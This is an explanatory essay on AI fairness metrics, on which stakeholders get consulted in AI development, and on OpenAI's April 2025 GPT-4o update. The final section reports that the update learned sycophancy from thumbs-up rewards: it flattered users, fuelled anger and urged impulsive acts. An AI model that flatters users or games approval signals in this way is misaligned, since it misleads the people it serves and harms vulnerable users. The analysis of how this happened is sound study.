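Corrected data would not remove the conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. The relation between the two sides' metrics comes from Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the prevalence, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high score who reoffend. In the hiring example this was precision.
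- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who have a low score. Recall is 1 − FNR.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but have a high score.

Take a group of N people. It contains Np reoffenders, and the score catches Np(1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. Among people with a high score, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false positives, so each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. The group therefore has Np(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing by N(1 − p), the number of people who do not reoffend, cancels N and gives the false positive rate:

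FPR = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − PPV) / PPV) × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows two groups of 1,000 in which the score has a PPV of 70% and an FNR of 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high score | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone with a high score | 500 | 200 |
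| False positives | 150 | 60 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A high score is equally reliable in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to receive one if they are in group A as they are if they are in group B.

A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but it would have to give up equal PPVs or equal FNRs. If it allowed a false positive rate of 30% in both groups and kept the FNR at 30%, group B would have 240 false positives and 140 true ones, so only 37% of its high scores would be correct. If it kept the PPV at 70% and cut group A's false positive rate to 7.5%, the score would miss 82.5% of group A's reoffenders. There is no conflict if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the score produces no false positives.

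The relation makes some gap unavoidable in Broward County, but not one as large as ProPublica found. If the score had missed 28% of white reoffenders, as it did of black ones, and the white PPV had still been 59%, the white false positive rate would have been about 32%, well below the 45% for black defendants. The actual white rate was 23%, and this further difference corresponds to the score having missed a much larger share of white reoffenders.

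### Who has reason to care about which rate

A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, which is measured by the positive predictive value (PPV). A defendant who intends not to reoffend wants to know how likely she is to get a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate.

| Rate | Who has most reason to care | What is at stake for them |
|---|---|---|
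| False positive rate | Defendants who will not reoffend, and their families | Jail, and perhaps a lost job, for a crime that was never going to happen |
| False negative rate | Possible victims, and the judge who released the person | A crime that detention would have prevented |
| Positive predictive value | Judges and jail staff who act on the score, and the vendor | How far they can trust a high score, and whether anyone will buy it |

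Chouldechova calculates how unequal error rates affect defendants under a simple rule that gives everyone with a high score the harsher penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties equals the gap between the harsh and the mild penalty, multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high score meant 30 days in jail and a low score none, then at the Broward County error rates, black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of 6.4 more days than white defendants who did not. Black reoffenders would also serve an average of 5.9 more days than white reoffenders, because a smaller share of them received low scores. Even if the overall error rates were equal, gaps could persist within smaller groups. Chouldechova found gaps even among people charged with minor offences who had similar records.

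Defendants' interests change when a high score brings help. The American federal courts use a different score to direct efforts at reducing risk, so a person who scores low may miss out on help. Defendants would then be among those most concerned about false negatives. We therefore need to know what a score is for before we can match a metric to a stakeholder.

### Asking people to choose

ProPublica took the defendants' side without asking them which metric they wanted. Four experiments have asked people directly, though about loans and jobs. Yuri Nakao of Fujitsu is an author of all four, and Lin Luo of the University of Glasgow led the three on loans, so the experiments are not fully independent of one another.

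In all the credit experiments, participants had no AI training and were the sort of people who might apply for a loan. They examined a model that rates applicants as good or bad credit using 20 features, such as savings, age and whether the applicant has a telephone. The model was right 76% of the time. No bank took part, and nobody's loan depended on the answers.

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) had 18 people rank their three favourite metrics in individual sessions, then put them in teams to agree on a choice. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) had 30 people spend nearly two hours each picking which features to protect, a metric for each feature and a threshold. The 18 participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* described in their own words what fairness meant to them, then turned that into measurable criteria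 with help from a researcher, who sometimes wrote code on the spot.

*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 837 American crowdworkers chose twenty times between two hypothetical job-matching models.

All three credit experiments offered the same eight metrics:

| Metric | What must be equal |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of each group rated good |
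| Equal opportunity | The share rated good among people whose credit really is good |
| Predictive equality | The share rated good among people whose credit really is bad |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity and predictive equality together |
| Outcome test | The share whose credit really is good among people rated good |
| Conditional statistical parity | The share rated good among people with, say, the same job or savings |
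| Counterfactual fairness | One person's rating before and after changing only, say, gender |
| Consistency | The ratings of similar applicants |

Equal opportunity is the lending counterpart of ProPublica's main complaint, because both concern people who deserve the good result and don't get it. The outcome test is closest to Northpointe's defence.

### What they chose

Experts who use this credit dataset usually protect age, gender and foreign worker status. Luo and colleagues analysed the answers of 26 of their 30 participants, who each chose about six features to protect and together chose 19 of the 20 available. Of the 26, 21 chose gender, 21 chose foreign worker status and 20 chose age, but 15 also chose whether an applicant has a telephone, and one called the use of that feature nonsense.

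These 26 people made 128 pairings of a feature with a metric. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, in 31 pairings, followed by metrics they invented themselves (28) and equal opportunity (20). They chose the outcome test and predictive equality at most three times in total, and never chose demographic parity. Nobody in the team experiment ranked demographic parity first either. This is awkward for regulators because demographic parity underlies a common American legal benchmark, under which one group's rate of good results must be at least 80% of another's, so a bank could pass the legal test and fail most of the criteria that these 26 people wanted.

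The participants were also strict. For four of the most popular pairings, they would tolerate an average gap of between 3.2% and 6%, while developers often accept 10%. In the team experiment, the average for groups was 9.28%, and individual answers ranged from 0% to 30%. But when the researchers asked how much unfairness they would accept, no answer made loans scarcer or more expensive. If a lower threshold had that effect, people might well choose a higher one.

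When people had more freedom to set criteria, many made rules about inputs instead of outcomes. Of the 47 criteria in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, 18 were rules about inputs, such as leaving gender out of the model or giving credit history the most weight. Twelve of the 18 participants wrote at least one. The 26-person analysis had excluded such answers, dropping four people entirely and some of the answers of three more. This kept the study focused on outcomes, but it left out a view that proved popular once a study allowed for it.

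Three of the people who wrote their own criteria also proposed measuring the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model wrongly rates as bad, which was not among the eight metrics offered. This is the lending counterpart of the false positive rate among defendants, but the three applied it to all applicants together rather than comparing groups.

The job-matching experiment had different results. Each screen showed ten applicants with their race, their expertise, whether an employer had hired them, and the predictions of two models that disagreed about two of the ten. From participants' choices between the models, Yokota and Nakao estimated how much weight each person gave to seven metrics and sorted people into five clusters. The two largest clusters held 89% of the sample and showed no particular preference on the fairness metrics. They differed on precision and specificity (the share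 of unhired applicants whom the model correctly predicted would not be hired).

This split is weak evidence. The paper's results and discussion contradict each other about which cluster favoured precision. Both metrics also fall when a model wrongly predicts that someone will be hired, so it is hard to tell from only twenty choices which one a person cared about. Overestimating how much someone cared about one metric tends to mean underestimating the other, and this error alone could produce two opposite clusters. The participants also do not represent ordinary job-seekers well, since 94.8% reported having built a machine-learning model. That figure is high enough to raise doubts about how carefully they answered.

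Employers made up 55% of one large cluster and 51% of the other, close to their 53% share of the whole sample. If people picked metrics out of self-interest, employers and employees should have ended up in different clusters. Someone's stake in a metric may not predict well whether they choose it, at least when the choice is hypothetical.

### Whether a group can agree

People in the same position also disagreed. In the team experiment, seven of the 18 participants preferred conditional statistical parity, six preferred counterfactual fairness and five preferred consistency. These counts include two people who could not choose between counterfactual fairness and consistency. The researchers then deliberately grouped people with different preferences together.

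The first team eliminated options by majority vote until it was split three to three, and then argued about the merits. In the second team, each member explained their ranking, but nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team accepted only unanimous decisions. The third team had five members because one didn't attend, and a few people did most of the talking in its debate. All three teams ended by combining conditional statistical parity, a group metric, with a test of how the model treats individuals. The first two put the group metric first, while the third put the individual test first.

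A member of the first team had a practical use for this combination, though combining metrics can also be a way to avoid choosing between them. The group metric would apply to the system as a whole, and counterfactual fairness would apply when somebody complained. This is similar to testing a system before launch and hearing appeals afterwards. Because the task covered only metrics, no team agreed on a threshold, and none had a complete success criterion.

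Luo and colleagues also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which is similar to how a food charity combined its stakeholders' votes. Conditional statistical parity won with 36 points to 23 for consistency. Counting points is quicker than negotiating, but people learn less from it. For example, during the first team's discussion, one member realized that consistency depends on a debatable judgment about who counts as similar.

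### Whether the choices were stable and workable

Priorities changed a little as people learned more. Ten of the 26 participants changed their list of features after working through the metrics, and eight of those ten moved only one feature. Most of the changes were near the top of the list, so they could matter if a bank acted only on the first two or three priorities. The choices seem fairly stable over two hours, but none of the experiments repeated the questions weeks later to test whether they last.

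Turning these criteria into working tests is harder. When participants in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* combined metrics, they always required the model to pass every one. One participant wanted both counterfactual fairness and demographic parity for gender. A model that ignores gender passes the study's counterfactual test, because changing an applicant's gender doesn't change the rating. But if men in the data have more savings than women, and the model favors applicants with savings, it will rate a larger share of men as good credit risks and fail demographic parity. To pass both tests, the bank would have to give savings less weight, and the model might then predict repayment less well.

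Checking a strict threshold also requires more data than a small test set provides. The credit experiments that reported a test set used 200 applicants. If 20 of them belong to a minority, one changed prediction moves that group's rate by five percentage points, so the test set is too small to show whether the model meets a limit of 3.2%.

Luo and colleagues suggest ways to resolve these disagreements, such as adopting the most popular pairings with the most common threshold, or ranking the requirements so that the higher one takes priority when two conflict. They warn that popular choices may reflect a society's prejudices. Their samples would make that hard to detect, because all but one of the 30 people they recruited had a university degree and 19 were between 20 and 30 years old. People whom banks have often refused might choose differently, and so might loan officers, who did not take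 part.

### Do laypeople misread the metrics?

A bank's engineers could object that none of this matters if the participants did not understand what they were choosing, and some evidence supports that objection. Nine of the 26 said the metrics took considerable time and effort to understand. Eight of the 18 in the team experiment found its software mentally demanding, and one of them called comparing the metrics "mind-twisting".

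Some explanations also contain mistakes. A participant who combined counterfactual fairness with consistency thought that satisfying one would satisfy the other, but a model can ignore gender completely and still rate two nearly identical applicants differently because one falls just below its cut-off. In the team experiment, a member opposed group metrics, arguing that they would give women more credit until their approval rate matched men's. That describes demographic parity, but the metric under discussion compares people who have, for example, the same job.

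The best evidence on the other side is that the people who wrote their own criteria averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question quiz on fairness concepts at the end. They also rated their overall workload fairly low, at 7 on a scale that goes up to 21, although they rated mental demand at nearly 12. The three people who worked out an error rate for themselves had clearly understood something about how a model can fail. Still, the quiz came right after about an hour and a half of guided work, which a bank could hardly offer every applicant.

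So the objection holds against collecting metric choices through a quick online form. It is weaker against asking people what they want protected, because someone who confuses two metrics can still have a clear and reasonable view that owning a telephone should not affect a loan decision. An engineer can translate that view into a metric, but the person who holds it needs to check the translation. In the experiment with the quiz, participants reviewed and confirmed each criterion that a researcher had helped them formulate, then saw how the model scored on it.

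## Whom commercial AI teams consult

Researchers in the loan experiments sought out people whom a bank might turn down. Companies that build AI systems rarely do this, even when their own staff expect a system to affect people who will never use it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares published guidance for companies with what people in the industry say they do.

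### What the guidance expects

Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the World Health Organization and Amnesty International. They left out companies' own guidance so they could compare outsiders' aims with commercial practice. The documents give five main reasons for involving stakeholders. The table's last column shows how far Kallina and colleagues think current practice delivers each benefit.

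| Expected benefit | Organisations (of 29) | What it might mean for the hiring software | Delivered at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing decision power | 26 | Applicants help decide what the software is for | Very low |
| Understanding the setting | 26 | Supervisors explain why good candidates have gaps in their CVs | Medium, narrow |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | A carers' group warns that career breaks will count against people | Medium, narrow |
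| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Applicants learn that software scores them, and how | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Outsiders audit the rejections | Low, narrow |

"Narrow" means that the benefit mostly reaches customers and users, or covers only legal compliance. "Rebalancing decision power" is a loose phrase, because some of the documents call for citizens to help decide which AI systems should be built, while others call only for affected communities to have a voice, which a company could provide through a consultation.

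### What practitioners reported

Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI. Each answered most questions about one system, and ten also gave interviews of about an hour.

| Group | Expected the system to affect it | Involved it | Involved it, among those who expected an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 75% | 58% | 60 of 97 |
| Affected non-users | 32% | 11% | 6 of 42 |
| General public | 28% | 4% | 3 of 37 |

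Domain experts were the only other outside group that respondents mentioned often (23%). Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. But so few teams involved non-users or the public that the test could have detected only a very large difference for those groups. Of the 88 respondents who expected no effect on non-users, for example, 8 had involved some. The survey is therefore good evidence that teams rarely involve these groups, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that expected harm makes no difference to whom they involve.

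Respondents' motives for involving stakeholders were mostly commercial. They said they wanted to understand stakeholders' needs (58%), make the system easier to use (48%) or meet customers' expectations (41%). Only 11% wanted to give some control to the people affected. Legal requirements motivated 28%, who ranked them second among their reasons.

Respondents said the developer team (44%), top executives (35%) and the legal team (35%) decided whom to involve. An ethics owner, an employee responsible for ethical questions, had a say in 14% of cases, and a user researcher in 9%.

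Outsiders usually came in late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), and by that stage a team has normally decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objective with its users or with affected non-users. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's management had set it. Three had used outside opinion to check whether the objective was worth pursuing. Outsiders could comment on how well a system met its goal but seldom on the goal itself. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites an earlier study, based on published research and interviews with practitioners, which also found that most participation happened after the main design decisions.

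Consulting people is also no use if managers want a particular answer. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders told them could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One had warned of serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared only about bad press. *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experience from interviews with nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts in late 2022 and early 2023. One practitioner recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants.

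The survey has clear weaknesses. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Prolific had no filter for AI practitioners, so Kallina and colleagues used related skills and screening questions to find them. A quarter of the sample had worked on AI for less than a year, 84% lived in Europe and 82% were men. About two-thirds of the systems were for internal use, so the figures may not describe consumer products well. The survey also probably attracted people who like the idea of involving stakeholders, so ordinary practice may be worse than they reported.

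### How teams choose metrics and groups

*Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2021) followed teams as they tried to set criteria. The study held interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, though only seven teams finished. Their task was to plan a test with separate results for each group of people, following the approach of Barocas and colleagues.

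Some teams had a standard metric, such as the share of words that a transcription system gets wrong, but most did not. A team working on text prediction usually measured how often people accepted the system's suggestions, but one member pointed out that usage doesn't show whether the feature achieves what it should. The team invented new metrics for the quality of the output and the severity of failures.

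Published research offers many metrics, but they don't necessarily suit a team's product. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. More than half assess the model and 43% assess its output, while a quarter assess how users interact with the output. Many come with no guidance on what value should count as a failure. A team that uses one of these measures still has to choose the threshold, and may be measuring something far from where people experience the harm. Practitioners who build products on other companies' language models have a similar problem. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 of them, notes that they have to judge qualities that depend on the setting and are often hard to define.

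The clearest dispute in the workshops concerned software that detects fraud in money transfers. The fraud-detection side wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side did not want it to label nearly every client a fraudster. The team brought both sides together and, according to one member, eventually gave in to the business side. Its technical manager explained that "in our case the customer defines what is the best metric". The customers were the companies running the transfer platforms, so they set the criteria, and nobody asked the people whose transfers the software might wrongly flag.

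Those people may have gained from the outcome, since they and the platforms both dislike false alarms. But a platform mainly has reason to care about the total number of false alarms. It has less reason to care whether they fall mostly on one group, such as migrants sending money home, unless that group is a large part of its business. When the team discussed fairness between groups, it found that it couldn't choose a metric without going back to its stakeholders.

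No team could test every group it had listed, so the researchers asked the teams how they would rank the groups. The teams considered how bad the harm seemed, how easily they could get data or fix the problem, how a failure would look in the news, and which markets mattered most to the company. Each of these considerations can favour people who are already well served. One participant gave British English as a problem that the team could fix quickly, although language software serves other groups worse. Worrying about headlines helps groups that can make a complaint go viral. This largely fits Mitchell, Agle and Wood's model, in which managers respond first to parties with power.

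The teams that Madaio and colleagues studied had little time for this work. The two workshops were two to six weeks apart, and although the researchers encouraged participants to continue planning in between, none of the teams had discussed the subject when they came back. The study predates the spread of chatbots, but agreeing on a metric is still a problem. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners across 23 countries, concludes that teams need to agree with stakeholders on what fairness means in each setting and how to measure it.

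### Whether practitioners can speak for the public

Without contact with the people affected, Madaio's participants suggested relying on their own team members' experiences. That would work if practitioners wanted roughly what other people want. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* by surveying 743 people chosen to match the United States census, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 516, 607 and 140 left.

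Each person picked the five most important values for AI from a list of 12. Of the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. But when people rated how much each value mattered in a particular system, such as one that predicts disease or recommends films, practitioners gave most values lower ratings than the public did. After the researchers adjusted for people's backgrounds, practitioners rated even fairness slightly lower.

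Among practitioners, 52% called themselves liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched sample. Jakesch and colleagues attribute about 27% of the difference over fairness to politics, and about 15% of practitioners' lower ratings overall to the small numbers of women and black people among them. By these estimates, a more representative workforce would reduce the difference in ratings, but most of it would remain.

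A company could not simply adopt the public's list of values, though. The census-matched sample split almost evenly when fairness conflicted with performance. Across all three samples, people preferred performance for the medical system and the film recommendations, but fairness for the bank and the advertising company. Values are also too general to serve as criteria, since putting safety first does not set a limit on missed tumours.

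The practitioners were not a random sample either, since 156 of the 175 answered an open call on Twitter. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) also compares practitioners' views on AI development with the public's. Its respondents were mostly Millennial Europeans, and 30% of those representing the public worked in other parts of the technology industry. The 2022 survey is still the better source on the views of a whole population, though it covers only the United States and predates ChatGPT.

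### The companies' reasons

Companies have practical reasons for consulting so few people, some of them good. In interviews with Groves and colleagues, practitioners described participation as expensive, slow and hard to justify to coworkers. One said that a company has to invest in people before it needs anything from them. Few practitioners had training in social science or experience with community groups, and it was often unclear who was responsible for the work. Some also held back because they feared exploiting people or producing the token participation that critics complain about.

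Non-commercial teams can face these difficulties too. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) reports on a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot for teaching. The experts who helped the team grew tired of repetitive tasks, and their limited knowledge of AI made it hard for them to design evaluation criteria. They also worried that their knowledge would end up in the training data.

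Cost is a good reason not to hold a citizens' jury for every new feature. It is a weaker explanation for why companies test prototypes with users but don't talk to affected non-users. For hiring software, interviewing ten rejected applicants might take more effort than interviewing ten recruiters, because the applicants are harder to find, but probably not vastly more. The bigger difference is that the recruiters' employer pays for the software.

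Confidentiality raises two concerns, intellectual property and users' privacy. One of Groves's interviewees said that publishing the details of participatory work could give away intellectual property. Companies could still consult people without publishing the details, since they already show unfinished products to outside testers. The secrecy also makes practice hard to study. Groves and colleagues concluded that labs probably did little participatory work, but could not rule out projects that their interviewees didn't know about. The companies have a stronger case on privacy. The teams Madaio studied couldn't easily check whether a system worked worse for one ethnic group, because their companies restricted the collection of personal data. Several considered asking their own employees for such data instead, but one participant noted that this would mostly tell them about people who write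 and talk like the developers.

Speed matters most when a competitor may launch first. A product manager in Madaio's study described pressure to support many languages and places at once and to release more, faster. A company under that pressure can't wait a year for a community to reach agreement. But the need for speed is a weak reason to consult people late, because a few conversations before the work starts take less time than rebuilding a finished product.

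General-purpose models raise a harder problem because nobody can list everyone they will affect. One lab in Groves's study brought members of the public together to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the lab saw little use in it. Practitioners on product teams got clearer answers because participants could picture the product. This fits the "participatory ceiling" that Suresh and colleagues describe. *Participatory AI* relays the argument that participation could match the scale of commercial AI only with comparable investment in participatory infrastructure. No company in these studies had made such an investment.

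### The people who make the data

Kallina's survey asked about users, non-users and the public. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed people who don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They call them secondary stakeholders, people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. The 12 interviewees were researchers, developers, activists and data workers, who label, write or moderate material that companies use to train models. Such people can also matter to evaluation. Jakesch and colleagues point out that crowdworkers already help produce the data developers use to evaluate their systems.

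Ajmani and colleagues judge participation by whether people know what they are contributing to, agree to it, and can influence what happens. Each condition depends on the one before. Most of the data workers' participation fell short of all three. One woman, a paid content moderator on contract, didn't realise that her work was training an AI system. She had agreed to a "slightly challenging" job and ended up watching violent footage from a war in her home country. A volunteer moderator of an online community knew that AI companies used her work and objected, but could withdraw only by leaving the community. Another woman labelled images for pay until a task involving photographs of border crossings made her wonder what the labels were for. She later became an activist for data workers' rights.

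In one better case, a mental-health company hired a clinician to label therapy sessions, told her what the labels were for and let her turn down sessions she found too upsetting. This shows that a company can meet at least the first two conditions when it employs people directly. Meeting them is much harder with material from the open internet. A researcher who trained models on public datasets wrote blog posts to tell people about language models, but had no way of knowing whether the people who produced the data ever read them. The interviews show that a list of the people affected by a system's decisions can miss people whose work went into it, though twelve interviews are too few to show how common any of these experiences are.

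### Putting different questions to each role

If a developer's staff decide whom to consult, an outside evaluator can still check whom they missed. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) presents a prototype procedure for doing so. The evaluator first finds the people who fill six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A chart shows how much responsibility each role has at each stage, from deciding what problem the system should solve to monitoring it after launch. The evaluator uses the chart to decide which stages to ask each person about.

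The evaluator also collects data, code and documents, then grades the team's process and its outcome separately on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". On whether a system suits the organisation, for instance, the process gets the lowest grade if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome gets the lowest grade if the existing method is better in every relevant respect. Kim and colleagues wrote the scale from earlier tools and their own experience, and gave each part equal weight. An organisation that accepts the procedure therefore lets outsiders set some of its criteria.

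They tried it on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. A leader said the firm had pushed for the tool to show that it was doing something with AI. The team had not properly consulted the employees meant to use it, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool did badly in testing and never went into use. This case is the best evidence in these studies against the argument from cost, because a few early interviews with employees might have saved the firm the whole project.

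The other system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. An employee who would use it wanted to know what it did for the people seeking housing, but had no way to find out. The employee doubted that those people would understand the researchers' questions, and the researchers did not interview any of them. So a procedure designed to include affected communities has not yet been tried with them. Kim and colleagues also did not collect performance records or data for either system, so the grading of outcomes remains largely untested. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm with a commercial interest in assurance work.

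Companies may not volunteer for such a review. One of the six experts Kim and colleagues consulted could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it. Regulation may change that. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 10 of 58 respondents building systems for regulated industries had involved an outside risk assessor, compared with 1 of 62 in other industries. The regulated group also involved affected non-users more often (10 against 3), but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Few respondents in either group had involved the general public (2 of 58 and 3 of 62).

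## User approval as the measure in ChatGPT's April 2025 update

Users are among the outsiders whom AI companies consult most. OpenAI can consult them constantly, because anyone using ChatGPT can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on those clicks. The new version flattered users, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

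### Four checks before release

OpenAI had tested the update in four ways. It started with offline evaluations, in which staff run a model on fixed test sets covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. The people who wrote the questions and marking rules decide what counts as a good answer, and users take no part.

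OpenAI then did hands-on testing, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Employees who design model behaviour talk at length with the new version, looking for answers that feel helpful, respectful and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. These employees know the company's standard well, and their judgement is partly a matter of taste.

OpenAI's safety evaluations can block a launch. They mostly cover direct harm that a malicious user might do and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. If a model might have dangerous new abilities, the company also checks whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asks people inside and outside the company to try to provoke harmful behaviour. Outside testers can find faults, but OpenAI decides how safe a model must be. The company also had tests for deception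 and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Of the four checks, only this one reflects the judgement of ordinary users, which it averages across them.

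### How the clicks changed the model

OpenAI also used the clicks in training. It has a model write answers to a prompt, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. OpenAI's primary signal had been limiting flattery. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this addition and other changes, meant to make better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the primary signal.

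For example, suppose someone asks ChatGPT to assess a weak business plan, and the model could give a frank answer or a flattering one.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score on the click signal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total with the primary signal alone | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Total with 20% of the weight on clicks | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Total with 40% of the weight on clicks | 0.64 | 0.72 |

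The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the clicks carry more than about 29% of the weight. This can happen without anyone wanting flattery, and even though the frank answer always scores higher on the primary signal.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) thinks OpenAI probably trained a second model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this predictor was too easy to exploit. Lambert also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. People click thumbs-down out of frustration, which is fairly easy to interpret, but a thumbs-up may reward whatever keeps people engaged. Lambert quotes another researcher, John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer. Users who click are always judging answers to their own prompts. Someone rating advice about a stranger's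 quarrel would have less reason to prefer the answer that takes the stranger's side.

Using clicks in both training and the A/B test also weakened the test. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, so good results could not show whether the training had gone wrong.

### The decision to release

The offline scores were good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective remarks were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update, citing the reactions of users who had tried the model, and later called this "the wrong call".

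In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the programmer Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers' judgment. Lambert is more forgiving. Lambert estimates that the company had something like hundreds of signals to look at, and engineers are used to trusting what they can measure. Lambert also disagrees with the well-respected people in AI who suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose.

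Blaming OpenAI for ignoring its testers is partly hindsight, since testers could probably say "slightly off" about many harmless updates. The clearer, earlier failure was that no release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had already written that it didn't want flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown-up mode* reported that the company's guidelines asked for a "firm sounding board" that would not simply hand out praise. OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had also not yet become part of the release process. Without a metric or threshold for sycophancy, the company could enforce its guideline only through testers' impressions, which it had to weigh against quantitative results.

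### Approval now and benefit later

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Encouragement may earn a thumbs-up from someone drafting a furious resignation letter at midnight, then cause them regret a month later. The thumbs-up records only the first reaction. Asking again after a month would be better, but satisfaction still isn't the same as benefit. A person who has come to depend on a chatbot for reassurance may be satisfied with it while seeing less and less of their friends.

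Averages also hide the people most at risk. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* reports an estimate that conversations related to mental health affect 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users. In an A/B test with 100,000 people, that would be 70 to 150 people. If all 150 changed from approving to disapproving, the overall approval rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. Some might not disapprove, because a person in a manic phase may well like an answer that agrees with them. Yet among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time, the same percentages correspond to 350,000 to 750,000 people.

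None of the four checks included the people around the user. A partner on the other side of a quarrel, or a parent worried about a son who talks to ChatGPT all night, cannot rate its responses. Some disputes over harm have instead gone to court, which can impose consequences that user ratings cannot, but only after the harm has happened. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has coordinated several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

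### New release rules and clinical advice

OpenAI changed its rules within a week of the rollback. It promised to consider blocking a launch over deception, invented facts, or problems with personality or reliability, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, announce even small updates, list their known limitations and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

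These rules mainly give OpenAI's own testers more influence. The volunteers are outsiders, but OpenAI only consults them and still makes the decision itself. They will probably be keen users, so their feedback may be a poor guide to how a model affects someone who is lonely or unwell.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise it on mental health and help evaluate its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the number of mental-health experts involved at more than 170. This work was separate from the health benchmarks that physicians write for the company, and it covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI, the last of which the release process had missed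 in April.

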